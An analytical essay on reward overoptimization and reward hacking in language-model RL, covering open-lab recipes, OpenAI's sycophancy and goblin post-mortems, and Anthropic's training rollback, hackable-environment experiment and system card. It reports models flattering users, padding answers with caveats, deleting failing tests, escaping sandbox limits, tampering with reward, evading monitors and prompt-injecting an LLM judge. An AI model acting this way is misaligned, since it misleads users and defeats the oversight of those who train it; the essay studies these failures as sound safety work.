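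Karpathy's argument is stronger than the example he gives for it. Willison points out that the voice mode runs on a much older model from the GPT-4o era, so the comparison is partly between an old model and a newer one. Karpathy also said that businesses pay more for coding, so most of the team works on it. For that reason, coding would have improved faster even if learned rewards were perfectly reliable.

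The scale of the infrastructure is further, but weak, evidence of how much of the reward came from programs. The commentary on Kimi K3 reports 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code, across training and evaluation. But an LLM judge may still grade the work done in a sandbox, as in Kimi K2.5.

Wang and colleagues argue that people wrongly assume verifiers are robust to reward hacking, when most check only the final answer. A policy can guess the answer, or invent its reasoning after the fact, and still earn full reward. R1-Zero's AIME scores can't rule this out, because AIME also checks only the final answer.

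MiniMax edited its training data to make its verifiers harder to hack. It removed true-or-false questions, which a policy can guess, and rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the policy had to produce the answer itself. These fixes, made before training, apparently lasted, whereas the fixes MiniMax made to its judge in advance did not. Verifiers can be hacked, but this comparison still supports the view that they are much easier to protect from hacking than learned rewards.

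Training runs that use verifiers also hit limits unrelated to the reward. In MiniMax's early experiments, a small numerical mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them kept reward from growing at all. Later, as MiniMax allowed longer outputs, the ends of some answers became garbled. MiniMax traced this to an imbalance in the updates, which arose because wrong answers grew longer much faster than right ones. The garbled text resembles Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh", so someone who saw only the output could easily have blamed the reward.

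Another reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest. R1's results give this some support. Reasoning-only RL raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 17.8 to 28.2, and on a test of code editing from 6.7 to 25.6. When Moonshot applied Toggle only to maths and programming, answers to science and general-knowledge questions also became shorter. But all of these tasks have right answers. R1's reasoning-only stage raised its AlpacaEval score by under six points and lowered its Arena-Hard score by almost four, so verifiers seem to improve what a model can work out much more than how it writes to people.

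That leaves learned rewards to shape how a model expresses its answers. DeepSeek needed them to make a strong reasoning model pleasant to use, and Moonshot uses them to control how much praise, detail and confidence an answer contains. R1's AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points in a stage that included at most 400 steps of training with learned rewards. Even a short stage can therefore have a large effect, and a lab could do nearly all its RL with verifiers and still release a model whose tone came from a flawed reward model.

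The argument that labs sidestepped the problem explains the long training runs better than it explains the finished models. MiniMax and Moonshot did the work of maintaining a learned reward, which DeepSeek avoided. In 2026 Moonshot put judges into more kinds of training. This suggests that it found the work manageable, since a company would be unlikely to extend a method that kept ruining its runs, though the judges may still have needed repair.

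### From open recipes to closed labs

Open developers are now close enough to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their experience to be relevant to those companies. Kimi K3 topped a blind web-development leaderboard within hours of its launch, ahead of every closed model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Its developers must have dealt with many of the same problems as the closed labs, at a similar scale.

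Published successes are better evidence about what closed labs can do than published failures are, because any lab can copy a published remedy such as Moonshot's critic updates. DeepSeek reports that it couldn't trust a reward model past a few hundred steps, but a closed lab may already have a better one, built with more expert graders, more user feedback and larger judges. The closed lab may also train for much longer, which would make overoptimization more likely even with a better reward model.

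The closed labs could also divide their RL quite differently. OpenAI's reported "universal verifier" would, if it works as described, allow long runs on tasks that DeepSeek treated as unsafe for RL. We can't tell from the open recipes whether this is happening. But they make it unlikely that overoptimization had gone away by 2025, because three capable companies were still designing their training around it, each in a different way.

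## OpenAI's two post-mortems on rewards that changed ChatGPT's behaviour

OpenAI publishes far less about its training than DeepSeek or Moonshot, but it has twice explained how a reward changed the behaviour of a released model. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and over the following year ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI doesn't say how it computed either reward. Both were almost certainly learned, because a simple program can't predict which answers users will like or tell whether an answer is playful.

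### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in under a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested many small training changes separately for each update and then combined them. The RL stage used a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

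The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

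A small addition can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the user-feedback reward scores it three points above. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.6 points (−0.9 + 0.3). If it makes up 30%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points (−0.7 + 0.9). Flattery is rewarded once the share passes 25%. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

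OpenAI has not confirmed that it used a reward model for the ratings either. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Lambert infers that it did. He is very likely right, because the policy writes new answers during RL that no user has rated.

It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was the company's first reward based on user ratings. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used them only indirectly, for example to select training data.

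The update did well on nearly every test. Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. For the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the released version, known internally as HH, stood out in this test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day.

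The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so it was a poor check on a model trained to earn good ratings. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the training reward and the test result.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, and that its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion stayed outside the formal review, but the warning seems to have been more specific than OpenAI described in its post. The company released the update because users in the test had liked it, and later called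 this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Complaints followed at once. The model told one user that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". In a more worrying exchange that Lambert uses in a lecture, a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this incredibly powerful. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

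OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the "last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. So if the thumbs reward was new in April, it can explain only part of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

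### Too much optimization, or the wrong reward?

Lambert calls the GPT-4o case "partially bog-standard over-optimization". On this view, the user-feedback reward was the easiest one to raise, so the policy kept raising it after its answers had stopped improving. This is consistent with the good scores before release and the complaints afterwards.

The alternative explanation is that the reward measured the wrong thing from the start and the policy learned what was rewarded. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) provides the theory for this explanation. In its idealized version of RL, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common if the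 answers that agree have a higher average e^(βr) than the answers that correct it.

Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer half a point above every correction. Agreement rises to 41% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 4. The reward model's bias is the same in both cases, but more training increases its effect.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for this bias in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a sign that the user believed something false, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. Since the reward models favored correction on most prompts, a developer who looked only at the average across all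 prompts could miss the problem.

Thumbs ratings may encourage sycophancy more than ordinary preference data does, because the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. If that person holds a false belief, they may prefer an answer that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic, but they did not test it. Lambert notes that John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2022 scaling law paper, has suggested the same thing.

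The theory can't rule out overoptimization, because it assumes a reward model with unlimited data and therefore no errors of its own. Its formula even allows a similar effect, in which agreement falls at first and rises only under stronger optimization. This may happen because, when β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh all the rest.

The closest published experiment is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a reward model to predict when a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart. Users do this for about one in 1,000 messages. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each for roughly 10,000 steps. All three had weights of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million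 prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The policy learned to say goodbye because people often use a heart to end a conversation. In the reward model's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. One version of the policy answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

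The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts, and the trained models did receive more of them. The helpfulness score fell because the policy got better at earning hearts, which are only loosely related to helpfulness. This supports the view that the reward was flawed from the start. But Han and colleagues compared finished models with different weights, rather than one model at different stages of training, so their results don't show whether helpfulness rose before it fell.

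Biased ratings are also the better explanation for GPT-4o, because users in the A/B test preferred the new version. If the policy had only exploited errors in a model of their ratings, users should have rated it lower. Quality could still have peaked during training under a biased reward, with answers improving early and becoming too flattering later. To check this, OpenAI would need to compare versions of the model saved at different points in training, and it has published no such comparison.

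Updating the reward model with new ratings helps if the model overrates answers that users dislike, but not if users themselves rate flattery highly. In that case, the lab has to give their ratings less weight or find another source of feedback. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

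### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

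The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and goblins were most common under Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* cites a chart in OpenAI's post showing that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

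Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. They therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest, or (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5).

That concentration alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, since a model told to be playful might mention more goblins anyway. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

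This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but it doesn't show by how much. It also doesn't show whether the reward favored the words themselves or the style around them, since an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and scoring it again, but it doesn't report doing so. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, so the Nerdy reward may explain the habit's growth better than its origin.

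### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

Reusing the model's outputs as training data could then reinforce the habit. Developers often use a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, including that of later models. If some highly rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its own answers may pass the habit on. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

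In OpenAI's training samples, the habit grew at nearly the same rate in ordinary answers as in Nerdy ones. In the released models, mentions rose to 1.6 times their previous level under the default personality, compared with about 40 times under Nerdy. The habit did spread, but most people who used ChatGPT would have seen much less of it than the training result suggests. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay published shortly after OpenAI's post, treats the two growth rates as nearly equal, which is true only of the training samples.

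OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell sharply. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5. That model was never offered with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained on the Nerdy reward, so the increase could have come from the reward, the fine-tuning data or both.

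OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's mentions of creatures as soon as they tested it in Codex. The company added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

The case for overoptimization is fairly strong under the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming, so a judge that read one answer at a time might have been right to score it highly. The problem was repetition across answers, which such a judge can't detect. The first few creature metaphors may have made ChatGPT more fun to use, but the reward would have kept reinforcing them long after people tired of them.

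But OpenAI published no measure of how much people enjoyed the answers, so its account can't demonstrate that rise and fall. On the other reading, the reward simply favoured creature words and the policy learned this preference, as policies learned the planted word preference in the CHERRL experiments. Neither reading fully explains the goblins outside the Nerdy personality, where the policy wasn't earning the Nerdy reward. Those came from generalization and perhaps from the reused data, so a more accurate reward for ordinary answers wouldn't necessarily have prevented them.

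### How the flaws reached users

In both cases, a modest bias was enough to change the model's behaviour. Each part of the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself, and the Nerdy reward only tended to give higher scores to responses with creature words. RL can turn a slight preference into a noticeable habit because it applies that preference over many updates.

Standard metrics were poorly suited to finding either habit. A correct answer to a maths problem is still correct if it mentions a goblin, and OpenAI says that no sharp drop in an evaluation score or spike in a training metric pointed to the cause. The company relied instead on people who noticed something odd in the answers. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that the goblins were unusually easy to find because anyone can search for a noun, whereas a search can't find a gradual change in how a model frames uncertain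 questions. Labs have probably missed other side effects, but we can't estimate how many from this case.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An A/B test that measures average satisfaction could easily miss this. OpenAI's test failed to detect GPT-4o's flattery, even though it was much less selective.

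The GPT-4o case is clear evidence that a flawed learned reward can limit what a lab can safely release. Going back to a version from before the sycophancy would also have made the model less capable. OpenAI instead chose to keep the newer skills, along with some of the flattery.

The goblin case is much weaker evidence for the safety-limiting sense, since OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 with an extra instruction. It fits "managed at a cost" better. The company lost a personality option and its staff spent time investigating, though it also gained new tools for auditing its models. OpenAI does not report ending a training run early or getting a less capable model because of the reward in either case.

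Meta's experiment comes closer to showing a limit on training itself. Han and colleagues write that tricks like the goodbyes put a "hard limit" on how far they optimize for hearts. They managed the problem by trying different weights and preferring the moderate one, which gave up most of the increase in hearts. This limited their use of the reward, but it doesn't seem to have limited the model's capabilities, since the heavier weight would have made the model friendlier and less helpful.

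OpenAI's posts don't contain enough detail for a similar assessment. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes the commentator John Pressman, who thought the sycophancy post was too vague to distinguish a mistake in deployment from a much more serious failure. OpenAI reports no measured rate of sycophancy before or after the update. For the goblins, it gives relative changes but no absolute rates in the text, so a 175% rise could mean going from one mention in 100,000 responses to one in about 36,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 364. Such posts are rare, and these two don't give the length of the runs or the design of the rewards, so training on the Nerdy reward could have run for 100 steps or 10,000 before the goblins became a nuisance.

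## Anthropic's account of reward hacking in its own training runs

OpenAI traced both habits after they had appeared in released models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes catching reward hacking while a model was still in training, and what it then did to the run. The company published the post on August 31, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Much of the post is about security, but one part covers the company's attempts that year to stop its training from rewarding cheating.

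### Three days of training undone

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with RL when it noticed two odd habits. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also kept piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and returned to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before it had learned these habits. It then changed the environments to keep the habits from recurring and resumed the run.

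If Anthropic had instead kept the model and used a monitor to decide which outputs to penalize from then on, the policy might have learned to evade the monitor rather than give up the habits. Anthropic worried about this in the summer, when it modified a new monitor for its training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues also support going back, since restarting from an earlier version was more reliable than continuing with an overtrained policy.

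The honesty reward is the clearest public case of a closed lab finding, in the middle of a run, that a policy was gaming a reward for a hard-to-check quality. Anthropic names the quality it wanted, the trick the policy used and the training it discarded. The case is also less ambiguous than GPT-4o's flattery. A caveat on every claim doesn't help a reader work out which claims are doubtful, whereas users in the GPT-4o A/B test liked the flattering answers, so it is hard to say whether that policy was exploiting the reward or giving raters what they wanted.

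A model can easily game such a reward by adding caveats. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, two of them doubtful, and a judge takes off a point for every doubtful claim without a caveat. If the judge mistakes 10% of sound claims for doubtful ones, an honest answer that flags only the two doubtful claims loses 0.8 points on average. An answer with ten caveats loses nothing, unless the judge also penalizes needless ones. Moonshot's rules for Kimi K2 had created the opposite pressure, towards too few caveats.

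Anthropic doesn't say in the body of the post what kind of grader produced the honesty reward. It was almost certainly a learned one, because a program can't easily tell whether an answer needs caveats. The notes to the reviewer also suggest an LLM judge, since a unit test ignores comments. Anthropic thinks the model picked up the habit of writing these notes in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer and carried it over to other tasks, much as ChatGPT's goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. It doesn't say whether the notes ever raised the model's score.

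It is harder to establish whether this was overoptimization in the strict sense. The honesty reward may have made answers more candid at first and only later more cluttered, or it may have favored clutter from the start. Anthropic didn't publish the reward curve or a separate measure of honesty, and it doesn't say which of the two habits would have justified the rollback on its own.

### More environments than anyone could check

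Anthropic had been building tools to catch this kind of behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it had detected only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. But by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the system flagged. Reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them.

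Anthropic had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Although no model gamed its reward in this case, the error could make later gaming harder to notice because the chain of thought is one place people look for it.

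In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Rewards and environments now have to follow a common specification, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another run. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and put them back only once they were fixed.

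The 10% covers everything from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. The mix could contain many LLM judges that are easy to fool, or most of the faults could be missing files. The figure also counts environments rather than the amount of training done in them, and a policy may never find the flaw in a hackable environment. It therefore doesn't show that Claude was hacking a tenth of its training.

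If an environment asks an agent to repair a program but leaves out a file the program needs, no honest repair can pass the tests, and only attempts that rig them earn reward. The policy therefore learns to cheat, even though the tests would have been adequate for a working task. Fixing this requires restoring the file, and a better reward model would not help. Anthropic reports that environments like this, along with those that are simply vulnerable to cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

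There is little to compare the 10% with. In June 2026 Auriel Wright, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, said on Latent Space that, as a rule of thumb, an environment failure rate above 5% means the problem is the harness (the software that runs the task), not the model. Anthropic's figure is at least twice that. However, Wright seems to be counting failed episodes (single attempts at a task), so a mix in which 10% of environments have some fault could still have a failure rate below 5%.

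The true share of faulty environments may also have been higher than Anthropic's figure. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and other flaws never triggered a flag. Anthropic doesn't say how often either happened. It has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag and is trying to make the automated flags more precise. Greater precision should also help the reviewers, since people who see many false alarms are more likely to dismiss a correct flag.

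### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

Anthropic suspects that flaws in its RL environments contributed to the unauthorized access it disclosed in July. To find out what such flaws can do, it trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real environments. A policy had hacked some of these during at least one real training run, and quality reviewers had found the others hackable.

The company then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on recent security incidents, with another language model making up the result of every tool call. The model strongly pursued high scores and would attack simulated systems, evade monitoring and tamper with its own reward to get them. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several publicly available Claude models. None of these misbehaved to the same degree.

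The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that reward hacking in training can make a model more willing to do harm in pursuit of a task, because the two versions differ mainly in the training on hackable environments. The comparison with the public models is weaker, because they differ from the experimental model in many other ways. In particular, Anthropic found that environments designed for alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward seeking, so these environments may explain the public models' better behaviour as much as the removal of bad environments does.

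The share of hackable environments was also far larger than in a normal run. All 80 were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of the environments in its production mix, some of them for other problems. The August post has no results for a mix with 10% or 1% hackable environments, which would help show how much each round of cleaning helps. It also doesn't report how many of the 80 used learned rewards. The experiment therefore tests the effects of reward hacking in general, and it can't show whether gaming a judge does more or less damage than gaming a test suite.

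It is less certain that flawed environments explain the real incidents. In a longer analysis published in September, Anthropic studied one of the problems it had identified, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task, and found no single root cause. This biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from RL runs but didn't become more common during training, which suggests that the environments weren't rewarding it directly. Adding more alignment environments reduced it. The other problem, recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal, is closer to what the experimental model learned.

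Anthropic has some stake in the environment explanation, since it makes the problem look fixable and suggests that the company's spring clean-up kept it from being worse. Outsiders have had little chance to check this explanation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

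### What the interruptions cost

Three days is probably a small part of the Mythos Preview run, but Anthropic doesn't give the run's length. Three days would be a tenth of a 30-day run and about 3% of a 90-day one. Anthropic lost so little time because it was watching closely. If it had found the caveats only at the end, it would have had to either repeat everything since the last clean checkpoint or release a model with the habit.

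Anthropic's account describes a good example of "managed at a cost", because the run could continue only after Anthropic discarded part of it and changed the environments. The account isn't evidence of a binding constraint in the capability-limiting sense, since nothing in it suggests that reward hacking ended the run early or left Mythos Preview less capable than it could have been.

The effect of the month-long freeze in April is harder to judge. Anthropic stopped making changes to its environments, but it doesn't say that training stopped. People interviewed by Epoch AI said that making good environments and tasks has become a key bottleneck in the industry, because a lab that adds compute to RL without them risks wasting much of it. So a month without new environments may have set capabilities back more than the three lost days did. But learned rewards were responsible for only part of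 that month, possibly a small part, since broken tasks, misconfigurations and the chain-of-thought error also contributed to the backlog.

The longest confirmed interruption to training itself came in the summer, when Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments on its pre-release models for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of its RL, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated monitor. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses were meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). A safety problem clearly limited training here, but it was mainly a containment problem, and a perfect honesty reward wouldn't have shortened the pauses.

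Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during the year. This large expense went toward protecting the company's systems and shouldn't be attributed to reward hacking.

Ongoing vetting probably takes more resources than the February rollback did. Every environment needs an automated review, and people must rule on the flags, for as long as the company keeps adding environments. Anthropic wrote in September that monitoring RL and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance, so the resources needed seem more likely to grow than to shrink.

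### Whether fixing the environments is enough

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that labs can't fix every hackable environment that may teach models to cheat, because there are too many possible hacks to patch one at a time. An agent that writes code and runs commands can take an enormous range of actions, and the range widens as labs train on longer tasks in more complex settings.

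The chance of encountering an exploit could rise quickly with task length. If each step has an independent 1% chance of offering one, a ten-step task has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 300-step task has about a 95% chance. Exploits are also becoming more complex and taking more steps, according to several sources cited in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

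Environments added to correct a bad habit can also teach the wrong lesson. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* considers a lab that wants its model to give up when a task is impossible. The lab adds one environment in which the code repository doesn't exist and another in which the file to be edited is missing, and rewards the model for saying so. The model may learn to stop only in the kinds of situation where stopping can earn reward. It might report a missing file but try to get around a missing password.

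The reply to these arguments is that a lab only has to make hacking earn less on average than honest work, even if it can't remove every opportunity to hack. Suppose an undetected hack earns 1 point, a detected one loses 1 point, and honest work on the same task earns 0.2 points on average. Hacking then earns more than honest work only if the lab detects fewer than 40% of attempts. Tripling the penalty lowers that threshold to 20%. So does repairing the task so that honest work earns 0.6 points, so fixing environments is useful even if some opportunities to hack remain.

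This works only if the policy can't tell where hacks are more likely to be detected. Suppose the lab detects 60% of hacks overall, but 90% in coding tasks and 30% in an equal number of spreadsheet tasks. The overall rate is well above the 40% threshold, but hacking a spreadsheet task still earns 0.4 points on average, twice as much as honest work. RL will reinforce hacking in spreadsheet tasks even if the model never reasons about the difference in detection. A model that has learned to behave because it expects to be caught may also cheat after release, when it has reason to think nobody is checking.

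Detection can also fail. MIRI quotes a finding by the researcher Thaman that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. These rationales often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which may mislead a monitor that reads them. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the summer's incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A language model used as a monitor can make the same errors as an LLM judge.

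*We need to RL less* proposes choosing easier tasks, ones the model can already pass in about four tries, so that hacks make up a smaller share of rewarded attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts at a task succeed by hacking. If another 25% succeed honestly, about one rewarded attempt in 26 is a hack. If only 0.5% succeed honestly, two in three are, and on an impossible task all of them are. The essay also recommends catching more hacks and making sure every task has an honest solution. But a lab that avoids the hardest tasks may give up some skills that models can learn only from those tasks, in which case reward hacking would limit capability.

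The debate is mostly about cheating that someone could in principle identify, such as an edited test or an invented result. The honesty reward is a harder case for both sides because there is no particular point at which adding caveats becomes cheating. One caveat may be exactly right and a fifth may be padding, so a monitor has no clear violation to detect and an engineer has no specific fault to fix. Anthropic needed a reward that could distinguish useful caveats from useless ones, and it hasn't said whether its February changes achieved that or only reduced the reward for this particular habit.

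## What system cards and outside tests can show

Anthropic published Claude Mythos Preview's system card almost five months before it disclosed, in August 2026, that it had discarded three days of the model's training. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests it ran on it. For a closed model, it is often the most detailed account outsiders get. About six of the more than 240 pages in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview are on reward hacking.

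Those pages list bad behaviour that Anthropic found when it reviewed the training run. The model had deleted failing tests, cited sources it hadn't consulted and retried a failed action hundreds of times. The list omits the two habits that led to the rollback, piling up caveats and writing notes to "the reviewer". Anthropic may have regarded both as fixed, since it had discarded that stretch of training. Even so, readers in April couldn't tell from the list that a reward for honesty had gone wrong.

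### What the reward-hacking section measures

Most of the reward-hacking numbers in a system card describe the finished model. Anthropic gives the model tasks built separately from the training environments and counts how often it cheats. On one set of coding problems that have no honest solution, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Anthropic reports that both rates are slightly lower than those of its earlier models. Since the instruction prevented nearly half of the hacking, the model could probably often tell a hack from a solution.

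In another test, the model gets an impossible task on a computer desktop, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user the email is missing, but a model that hacks the task writes a new email and forwards that. Mythos Preview hacked these tasks much less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both tests resemble a broken training environment, so they help predict what an agent will do when it gets stuck. But a model could score perfectly on both and still flatter every user, because neither test measures how training with an LLM judge has affected the tone or length of its answers.

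Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from training and flag anything surprising. The model being trained tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task in about 0.05% of episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, it gained or sought more access to its environment than the task allowed, for instance by opening a command line from a restricted desktop.

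These rates are far below 37.5% partly because most training tasks have an honest solution, so the model has less reason to cheat. The review is also better at finding reward hacking that stands out in a summary, such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox, than subtler kinds, such as adding a needless caveat to an answer.

The card does cover some qualities that learned rewards are likely to shape. In an automated audit, one language model led Mythos Preview through about 2,300 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored its behaviour for sycophancy, important omissions, needless refusals and other qualities. Anthropic reports improvements on essentially all of its safety and alignment measures. The judges were Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Anthropic found no sign that either favoured its own behaviour. They could still miss the same faults, as the training judge and gold judge did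 in Liu and colleagues' experiment at Meta. Even an accurate sycophancy score describes only the finished model, not how often Anthropic had to repair a reward during training.

One finding does involve a learned score. During internal use, an LLM judge repeatedly rejected an earlier version of Mythos Preview's work on a coding task, partly for valid reasons and partly because of a software error. The model then attempted a prompt injection against the judge and described it as such in its reasoning. Anthropic saw fewer than ten cases like this, thought the injections would fool very few judges, and found no cases in the final version. The attempts show that a frontier model can try to manipulate a judge without thousands of RL steps against that particular judge, but they happened after training, so they don't show that the model ever earned reward this way.

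Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the card, reports that the company screened its environments before training for possible reward hacks and for rewards that didn't match the prompt, and fixed numerous problems. But the company had not measured how well the screening worked, and it knew that the screening had missed some bad environments. The update doesn't distinguish flawed judges from flawed tests.

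### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2

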